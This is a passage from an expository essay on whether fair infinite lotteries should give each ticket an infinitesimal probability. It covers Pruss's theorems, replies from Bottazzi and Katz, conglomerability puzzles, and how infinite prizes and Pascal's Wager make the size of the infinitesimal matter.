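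The altered function also preserves comparisons of conditional probabilities. Given that the winner is ticket 1, 2 or 3, ticket 1 still has probability (2/ν)/(6/ν) = 1/3. In general, a conditional probability changes by at most an infinitesimal. So someone who uses the altered function will rank bets with finitely many outcomes and real payoffs exactly as before.

But the rescaling in Theorem 1 can break independence. Suppose two independent fair lotteries each give ticket 7 probability ε, so ticket 7 wins both with probability ε². With c = 2, each separate win has probability 2ε and the double win has probability 2ε², but independence would require 4ε². Independence from a fair coin toss is preserved, because the probability of heads together with ticket 7 goes from ε/2 to ε, which is still half of ticket 7's new probability.

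A defender of infinitesimals could use this to reject the altered function, since two unconnected draws should be independent.

### An alteration that preserves products

Theorem 2 avoids the problem by using an automorphism, a one-to-one map of the hyperreal system onto itself that preserves addition, multiplication and order. Pruss needs one that leaves every real number unchanged but moves some infinitesimals. Applying it to every probability produces a new probability function. If the map sends ε to ε′, it sends ε² to (ε′)², so independent events stay independent.

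The theorem requires the hyperreal system to have exactly κ members and be κ-saturated, for some cardinal κ greater than the number of real numbers. Saturation means, roughly, that for any set of fewer than κ conditions, if any finite number of them can be met together, then a single number in the system meets them all.

The proof starts from the fact that no first-order condition stated in terms of arithmetic and particular real numbers can single out ε. If one did, then by transfer exactly one real number would meet the same condition. That real number would also meet it in the hyperreal system, so it would have to be ε, which isn't real. Every such condition that is true of ε is therefore true of some other number. By saturation, there is a single number ε′, different from ε, that meets all of these conditions. They include being greater than 0 and smaller than every 1/n, so ε′ is an infinitesimal.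 A standard result in model theory then provides an automorphism that sends ε to ε′.

This alteration is also consistent with NAP's limit axiom, because applying the automorphism to NAP's limits gives another limit operation that obeys the same algebraic rules. Pruss finds the axiom unsatisfying because it requires only that a suitable limit operation exist for a given probability function, and different functions may use different operations. In ordinary calculus, by contrast, the limit is defined before anyone chooses the probabilities.

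Theorem 2 is a bigger problem for NAP than Theorem 1, because requiring independence doesn't help against it. But unlike Theorem 1, it depends on the saturation condition.

### The sum of the tickets

Bottazzi and Katz reply in a companion paper, *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020), that Pruss's altered measures are external. They use hyperfinite sets, which are internal sets that behave like finite ones even when their size is infinite. An internal measure on {1, …, M} must satisfy the transferred form of finite additivity, so the probability of the whole set is the sum of all M ticket probabilities. If each ticket has probability 1/M, the sum is 1. After the change in Theorem 1, each ticket has probability c/M and the sum is c, for example 2, but the altered function still gives the whole set probability 1.

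The same test rules out any automorphism from Theorem 2 that moves 1/M. If each ticket has a probability other than 1/M, the M probabilities can't add up to 1. So once we fix {1, …, M} as the set of tickets, there is exactly one uniform internal measure on it.

Bottazzi and Katz also call the altered measures "parasitic", meaning that we can formulate them only from the original measure, P. This is a less convincing reason to prefer P than the sum is, because we can reverse the transformation and get P back by multiplying the infinitesimal parts of P_c by 1/c.

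For a lottery on {1, …, M}, that reason seems to be more than mathematical convenience. If the M tickets exhaust the possibilities, their probabilities should add up to 1 whether M is 10 or infinite. But the tickets in the lottery on 1, 2, 3, … don't form an internal set, so this rule doesn't apply to them. A person who gives each ticket 2/ν still satisfies finite additivity and makes the same finite bets as someone who gives each 1/ν. Transfer makes internal measures easier to calculate with, but that doesn't make it irrational to have credences that transfer doesn't cover.

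Edward Nelson's version of infinitesimal mathematics, Internal Set Theory, has no external sets or functions, so Pruss's altered measures can't be formed in it. Bottazzi and Katz take this to show that Pruss assumes one of several foundations for mathematics. Adopting Nelson's theory would block the two theorems, but we would still have to choose M.

### The size of the grid

Bottazzi and Katz respond to the two spinners by replacing the continuous circle with a hyperfinite grid on which the spinners agree. For example, take a grid of five equally spaced points at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Doubling sends them to 0°, 144°, 288°, 72° and 216°. Each point appears once, so both spinners give it probability 1/5. The spinners also agree on any other equally spaced grid with an odd number of points, including an infinite odd number M.

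With an even number of points, the spinners have different probabilities for the same angles. On a grid of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, doubling produces only 0° and 180°, each from two starting angles.

An even grid also has a much larger problem with independence. If its points are numbered 0, 1, 2, and so on, doubling Y always gives an even-numbered point, so X + 2Y stops at an even-numbered point exactly when X does. Each of these events has probability 1/2, yet they always occur together. IanS, a commenter on Pruss's post, found a version that uses ordinary rational angles. An odd grid doesn't have this problem, because 2Y is uniform over the whole grid, so X + 2Y is independent of X.

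An odd grid therefore answers both of Pruss's spinner puzzles, but it is not symmetric under a half turn. If a half turn maps a grid onto itself, each point has a partner 180° away, and doubling sends both to the same place. So no grid with this symmetry can give the two spinners the same probabilities. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, get symmetry under all rational rotations by using a grid of m! points, where m is infinite. Because m! is even, the doubled spinner on this grid lands on 0° with twice the original probability.

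Settling on odd grids would not determine ε either. If a grid of M points is internal and odd, so is a grid of M + 2 points. Both make the spinners agree, but the first gives each point probability 1/M and the second gives each point 1/(M + 2), so Pruss's question about ε becomes a question about which grid to use.

Bottazzi and Katz accept that their conditions on a spinner don't determine a unique hyperfinite model. The conditions are regularity, a probability for every set, equal probabilities for internal sets with equally many points, and agreement with ordinary length up to an infinitesimal. They stress that the grid, once chosen, determines the measure. They argue that having several models is no defect, because a physical process can have more than one useful mathematical description. They add that real-valued models aren't unique either, since ordinary length can be extended in many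 ways to sets whose length it leaves undefined, while remaining uniform and unchanged by rotation.

The comparison with real-valued models is weaker than it looks. Those extensions all assign the same probability to every arc, and 0 to every single point. They differ on sets that have no ordinary length, whereas the hyperfinite models differ on the probability of a single point, which infinitesimals were supposed to supply. Bottazzi and Katz show that restricting attention to points, intervals and finite combinations of them yields a unique real-valued model with a regular hyperreal counterpart, but the counterpart still depends on the grid.

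Their point about modelling is stronger. An engineer who replaces a circle with a very fine grid needn't believe that the circle has exactly that many points, and a mathematician can use an infinite M in the same way. Pruss's argument concerns people who think that a rational agent's credence, or a ticket's chance, really is an infinitesimal. For them, the difference between 1/M and 1/(M + 2) should correspond to something in the agent or the lottery, and nobody has said what. Pruss returned to the spinners in a 2020 post, a few months after Bottazzi and Katz's reply, but he didn't mention their reply or discuss whether probabilities must be internal.

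### A family of probability functions

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers have proposed avoiding the choice by representing an agent's credences with a family of probability functions instead of a single one. The agent is then committed only to what is true on every function in the family. Pruss grants that this may escape the charge of underdetermination, because nobody has to justify choosing 1/ν over other infinitesimals.

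Giving each event an interval of hyperreal values may not remove the arbitrariness. If ticket 7's probability lies between 1/ν and 3/ν, the change in Theorem 1 with c = 2 puts it between 2/ν and 6/ν, and there is no evident reason to prefer either interval. A family of probability functions avoids the same problem only if it includes the altered functions along with the originals.

Every function in such a family can still give ticket 7 a positive probability, equal to ticket 8's, and a probability of 1/3 if the winner is known to be 7, 8 or 9. But the infinitesimal for ticket 7 varies across the family. If the family includes a function for every free ultrafilter, its members give Kremer-style sets probabilities close to every real number from 0 to 1, so the agent has no useful opinion about those sets.

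IanS suggested something similar about the spinners, that a single infinitesimal probability has no practical meaning but ratios between infinitesimal probabilities do. Whatever infinitesimal probability each ticket has, a person would refuse to pay any positive real price for a bet that gives a finite prize if ticket 7 wins, but could accept even odds on ticket 7 once told that the winner is 7 or 8. Pruss called this approach promising, but pointed to bets with infinite payoffs, where the size of an infinitesimal could matter.

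## What the dispute means for decisions under infinity

Even when the prize is finite, an infinitesimal chance of winning can lead to different choices from a chance of 0. Suppose someone offers you a free ticket in a fair infinite lottery. If the ticket has probability 0 of winning, its expected value (the prize multiplied by the probability of winning it) is 0, whether the prize is $10 or $10 billion. Going by expected value alone, you should be indifferent between having the ticket and not having it, even though it might win.

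In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) use an example to explain what it could mean to have an infinitesimal credence. Rene strictly prefers taking a free ticket with a $10 prize to rejecting it, but won't pay anything for it. The ticket is therefore worth more than 0 to Rene but less than any positive amount of money. If Rene values each dollar equally, Rene's credence in winning must be a positive infinitesimal.

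Rene might instead be following weak dominance, the rule that an option is better if it sometimes turns out better and never turns out worse. That rule applies even if the ticket has probability 0. But it can't decide between holding tickets 1 and 2 and holding only ticket 3, since each option wins in cases where the other loses. With infinitesimal probabilities, the pair is better because 2ε is more than ε. The pair is also better with Popper functions, which Benci and colleagues compare with NAP. Popper functions take conditional probabilities as basic and keep them real-valued, even when the condition has probability 0. Given that the winner is 1, 2 or 3, the pair has probability 2/3 of winning. The preference for the pair is therefore a good reason to want more than unconditional real probabilities, but it doesn't require infinitesimals.

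### Prize tickets for Williamson's coins

The two coins from Williamson's argument also raise a puzzle about preferences among three tickets with the same finite prize. The first ticket pays if the old coin lands heads on every toss, the second if it lands heads on every toss after its first, and the third if the new coin, which starts one second later, always lands heads.

The second ticket seems better than the first because it pays whenever the first does, and also if the old coin lands tails once and then heads forever. But Williamson argued that the new coin's run of heads is as probable as either of the old coin's runs. If so, the third ticket, which pays on the new coin's run, is exactly as good as each of the other two, so the second can't be better than the first.

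A defender of infinitesimals has to give up one of the two equalities, as in the original argument. Someone who gives all three events probability 0 and compares tickets only by expected value keeps both equalities, but has to be indifferent between the first ticket and the second. Adding weak dominance to break the tie brings the contradiction back. The way out is to say that the third ticket is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the others. So the puzzle is as much a problem for people who use probability 0 and want to respect dominance as for people who use ε.

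### An announcement that always favours the same lottery

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two lotteries to run. If it lands heads, the lottery is unfair, and tickets 1, 2, 3, … have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. If it lands tails, the lottery is fair, and each ticket has the same infinitesimal probability ε. You don't see the coin, but you hear the winning number. Lester Dubins described a version of this case in a letter to de Finetti, using probability 0 instead of ε, and Pruss adapted it to infinitesimals in 2012.

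If the winner is ticket 7, which has probability 1/128 in the unfair lottery, conditioning gives

P(fair | ticket 7) = ½ε / (½ε + ½ × 1/128) = 128ε / (1 + 128ε).

This is infinitesimal, and it remains so for ticket 100, where 2^100 replaces 128, because 2^100 is also finite. So the probability that the winning ticket came from the fair lottery is 1/2 before the announcement and infinitesimal after it, whichever ticket wins. This violates conglomerability, the rule that if an event's probability given each cell of a partition lies in some range, its unconditional probability lies in that range too.

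Even if the coin is biased so that the unfair lottery runs only one time in a million, the announcement of any number still makes it almost certain that the number came from the unfair lottery.

With finitely many tickets, the announcement can be evidence for either the fair lottery or the halving list, because the later tickets are more probable in the fair lottery and a fair draw usually produces one of them. With infinitely many tickets, no ticket is more probable in the fair lottery than on the halving list.

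Pruss points out that the problem can also affect beliefs about other subjects. Suppose a machine with access to the results of a drug trial runs the unfair lottery if the drug works and the fair one if it doesn't, then displays only the winning number. Anyone who knows how the machine works will become almost certain that the drug works, whatever number appears. In a blog discussion about the limits of probabilistic methods, Pruss (2012) suggested that such paradoxes may be only a symptom of a more fundamental problem, perhaps that some spaces of possibilities, such as the space of all laws of nature, have no natural probability measure.

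A bookmaker who knows no more than you do can exploit the change in probability. Before the draw, a bet that pays 1 if the lottery is fair is worth 0.50 to you, so you buy it for 0.49. After the announcement, it is worth only an infinitesimal amount to you, so you sell it back for 0.01. You lose 0.48 whichever ticket won and whichever lottery produced it.

### Should we condition on the ticket?

Howson replied that Pruss's argument depends on conditioning, and that this case gives us a reason not to condition. If you know in advance that conditioning will make you almost certain of the unfair lottery, and you still give it probability 1/2, Howson thinks you have implicitly rejected conditioning as a way of responding to the announcement. On his view, the conditional probabilities are correct, but you shouldn't adopt them as your new credences.

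De Finetti had noticed that another policy does better than conditioning when judged before the draw. Suppose you guess "unfair" if the winning number is 10 or lower and "fair" otherwise. You are wrong only if the unfair lottery produces a number above 10, which has probability 1/2,048, or the fair one produces a number up to 10, which has probability 5ε. So you have a better than 99.9% chance of being right. Someone who conditions always guesses "unfair" and has a 50% chance. Raising the cutoff above 10 always improves your chance slightly, so there is no best cutoff.

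Standard proofs that conditioning is the best policy assume either that there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence or that the probabilities are countably additive. Neither assumption holds here, so Howson can consistently reject conditioning.

But the cutoff policy is strange too. If ticket 11 wins, you guess "fair", although ticket 11 has probability 1/2,048 in the unfair lottery and only ε in the fair one. The policy succeeds overall because the numbers above 10 are together very probable in the fair lottery and improbable in the unfair one. That doesn't explain why you should guess "fair" once you know the number is 11.

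Howson also followed de Finetti in holding that probabilities are incoherent only if some finite set of bets guarantees a loss. Here the bookmaker needs a separate conditional offer for each of the infinitely many possible tickets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, go further and argue, from six puzzles about infinite decisions, that arguments from a guaranteed loss have no force in infinite cases. Excluding such arguments is reasonable if someone would have to make infinitely many trades. But in the two-lottery case, only the number of possible announcements is infinite, and a person who conditions makes just two trades, both for small finite sums, and still loses 0.48.

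Rejecting conditioning also weakens the case for ε, because one of the main reasons for giving every ticket a positive probability was that it lets us condition on learning which ticket won. Howson wasn't enthusiastic about the position that this reply protects, and doubted that saving regularity was worth the drawbacks.

De Finetti's theory, which gives each ticket probability 0, has the same problem. Conditioning on any ticket then lowers the fair lottery's probability from 1/2 to exactly 0. More generally, every real-valued probability that is finitely but not countably additive violates conglomerability on some countable partition. Nicholas DiBella showed in 2018 that the problem also arises for people who only rank events as more or less likely, without assigning them numbers. Countably additive probabilities avoid it on countable partitions, but they can't describe the fair lottery.

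The internal models that Bottazzi and Katz prefer also avoid non-conglomerability. On a hyperfinite set {1, …, M}, the finite calculation carries over by transfer, and the possible announcements balance out. The fair lottery nearly always produces a number large enough to reveal which lottery was used. But those numbers are infinite, so this doesn't help if every ticket has an ordinary finite number. Non-conglomerability is therefore a reason to doubt, as Pruss does, that the fair lottery on 1, 2, 3, … is coherent, but not a reason to give each ticket probability 0 rather than ε.

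### When the size of ε matters

If Alice gives each ticket an infinitesimal probability ε and Bob uses Pruss's rescaled probabilities, which give each ticket 2ε, they rank all bets with finitely many outcomes and real payoffs in the same order. Bottazzi and Katz say that Pruss's claim about preserving decisions has no merit because the rescaled functions are external. Being external is a reason to keep such functions out of nonstandard analysis, but it doesn't make Alice and Bob disagree about any such bet.

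They would disagree if we allowed infinitely many bets at once. Suppose the tickets are {1, …, M} and Bob gives each one probability 2/M of winning a prize of 1, so he will pay 1.5/M for each. Buying all M tickets costs 1.5 and wins exactly 1, so Bob is sure to lose 0.5. Bottazzi and Katz require the M probabilities to add up to 1, and this sure loss turns their requirement into a practical objection to 2/M. However, anyone who answers the two-lottery case by allowing only finite sets of bets can't use this objection.

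Unlike rescaling, changing the ultrafilter can change preferences even between finite bets. A bet on "odd" is better than the same bet on "even" under some ultrafilters and exactly as good under others. A bet that pays 1 if the winner belongs to one of Kremer's sets could be worth about 0.10 under one ultrafilter and about 0.90 under another.

An infinite prize makes the size of ε itself matter. Suppose a ticket costs 3/2 and wins a prize worth 1/ε:

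| | Alice, who gives the ticket ε | Bob, who gives the ticket 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | ε × 1/ε = 1 | 2ε × 1/ε = 2 |
| Expected value after paying 3/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 |

Alice should refuse the ticket and Bob should buy it, although they agree about every finite bet. The same is true at any price between 1 and 2. If the prize were worth 1/ε², both would value the ticket infinitely and pay any finite price for it.

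The automorphisms in Pruss's Theorem 2 can cause larger disagreements. In the hyperreal systems the theorem covers, one automorphism sends ε to ε², because no first-order condition about arithmetic and real numbers distinguishes the two. Someone using the resulting probabilities would value the ticket with the prize 1/ε at only ε² × 1/ε = ε, and would pay no positive real price for it.

Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinitely good afterlife makes it rational to live religiously, raises the same problem. Hájek and Jackson write in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that whether someone with an infinitesimal credence in God should wager depends on which infinitesimal the credence is and which infinite number measures the reward. If the credence is the reciprocal of the reward, for example, the expected reward is only 1, which may not outweigh what the person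 gives up by wagering. Wenmackers (2018) adds that combining infinitesimal credences with infinite utilities makes sense only within some non-standard decision theory.

Chen and Rubio supply such a theory for finitely many possible states. They use John Conway's surreal numbers, which include all the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones. Half of the infinite number ω is smaller than ω, so a better chance at an infinite prize is worth more. In one example, an agent has credence 0.5 in Zeus, who gives followers an infinite reward and atheists an equally large punishment. The agent also has some credence in Apollo, whose reward for atheists is of a far higher order of infinity. If the credence in Apollo is 0.1, atheism is the best choice. If that credence is infinitesimal, equal to the reciprocal of Apollo's reward, the reward adds only 1 to the value of atheism, and following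 Zeus is best.

A larger infinitesimal can reverse the choice again. If the credence in Apollo were 1/ω, Apollo's reward would still outweigh Zeus's, and atheism would be best. The theory determines the best choice for a given infinitesimal credence, but not which infinitesimal the agent should have. Rene's preferences don't settle this either, since they are consistent with every positive infinitesimal. Chen and Rubio say that 1/ω is a plausible chance for each ticket in a fair lottery with ω tickets, but they leave a full theory of infinite state spaces to later work.

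We could make the choice of infinitesimal irrelevant by using a single infinity that stays the same when we multiply it by any positive probability. Alice and Bob would then both value the ticket at infinity. But they would also have to be indifferent between a 90% chance of the prize and a 10% chance, which is a good reason to reject this kind of infinity.

### Could an eternal good settle the matter?

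If we can use infinite prizes to distinguish a probability of ε from one of 2ε, perhaps we can also use them to find out which is right. We could take a prize of known infinite value, ask what someone would pay for a ticket that might win it, and divide the price by the value to get the probability.

The obvious candidate for an infinite good is one that someone enjoys every day for eternity. Some religions hold that union with God is infinitely valuable even for a short time, but Pruss notes that they also tend to call it unimaginable, which makes it hard to use as a standard.

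The eternal good is hard to value because we have to decide which infinite number measures it. If each day is worth 1, NAP's way of counting gives ν for days 1, 2, 3, …, and a ticket with probability 1/ν of winning them is worth exactly 1. But if the enjoyment starts a day later, the total is ν − 1 under the original numbering and ν if we call the first day of enjoyment day 1. We also need a reason to add up the days in NAP's way, and that is just as controversial as adding up the tickets that way.

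Preferences alone can't determine which infinitesimal probability a ticket has. If we apply one of the automorphisms from Theorem 2 to both the payoffs and the probabilities, real payoffs are unaffected and infinite ones may change, but the ranking of bets with finitely many outcomes stays the same. Two people could therefore have the same preferences among these bets even if one assigns the ticket probability ε and the prize value 1/ε, while the other assigns ε² and 1/ε². An infinite prize can determine the ticket's probability only if something other than preferences first determines the prize's value.

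### Ranges and rankings

Benci and colleagues proposed using a family of probability functions to avoid choosing one infinitesimal, but the family gives little guidance about infinite prizes. Suppose it contains the rescaled function for every positive real number c. Under each function, a ticket with the prize 1/ε is worth the corresponding c. Whatever positive price someone asks, the ticket is therefore worth more than that under some functions and less under others. The agent can accept the ticket for free, but the family doesn't settle whether to pay 1 cent or $1 million for it.

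In *Underdetermination of Imprecise Probabilities*, a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, Thong (2022) argues that such families don't solve the choice problem. Some uses of probability, including calculating expected utilities, require us to choose at least one of the many equally correct values. Thong sets out conditions under which having to choose is a problem, and applies them to precise, imprecise and qualitative probabilities. Thong argues that qualitative probabilities, which only rank events, don't solve the problem either. This seems right for infinite prizes, since we can't work out how much to pay for ticket 7 just from knowing that it is as likely as ticket 8 and likelier than an impossible event.

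Hájek and Jackson make a similar point about Pascal's Wager. Someone who wants imprecise credences to be regular can use a range whose lower end is an infinitesimal instead of 0, but then the problems with infinitesimals apply to that lower end.

Thong proposes giving up regularity and requiring precise probabilities to be real numbers. Each ticket in the fair lottery then has probability 0, so no one has to choose a value for it. The ticket's expected value is also 0 for any infinite prize, since 0 times any infinite hyperreal or surreal number is 0. Someone who goes by expected value will therefore pay nothing for a ticket that could win an eternity of good days, and will need a further rule, such as weak dominance, even to accept it for free.
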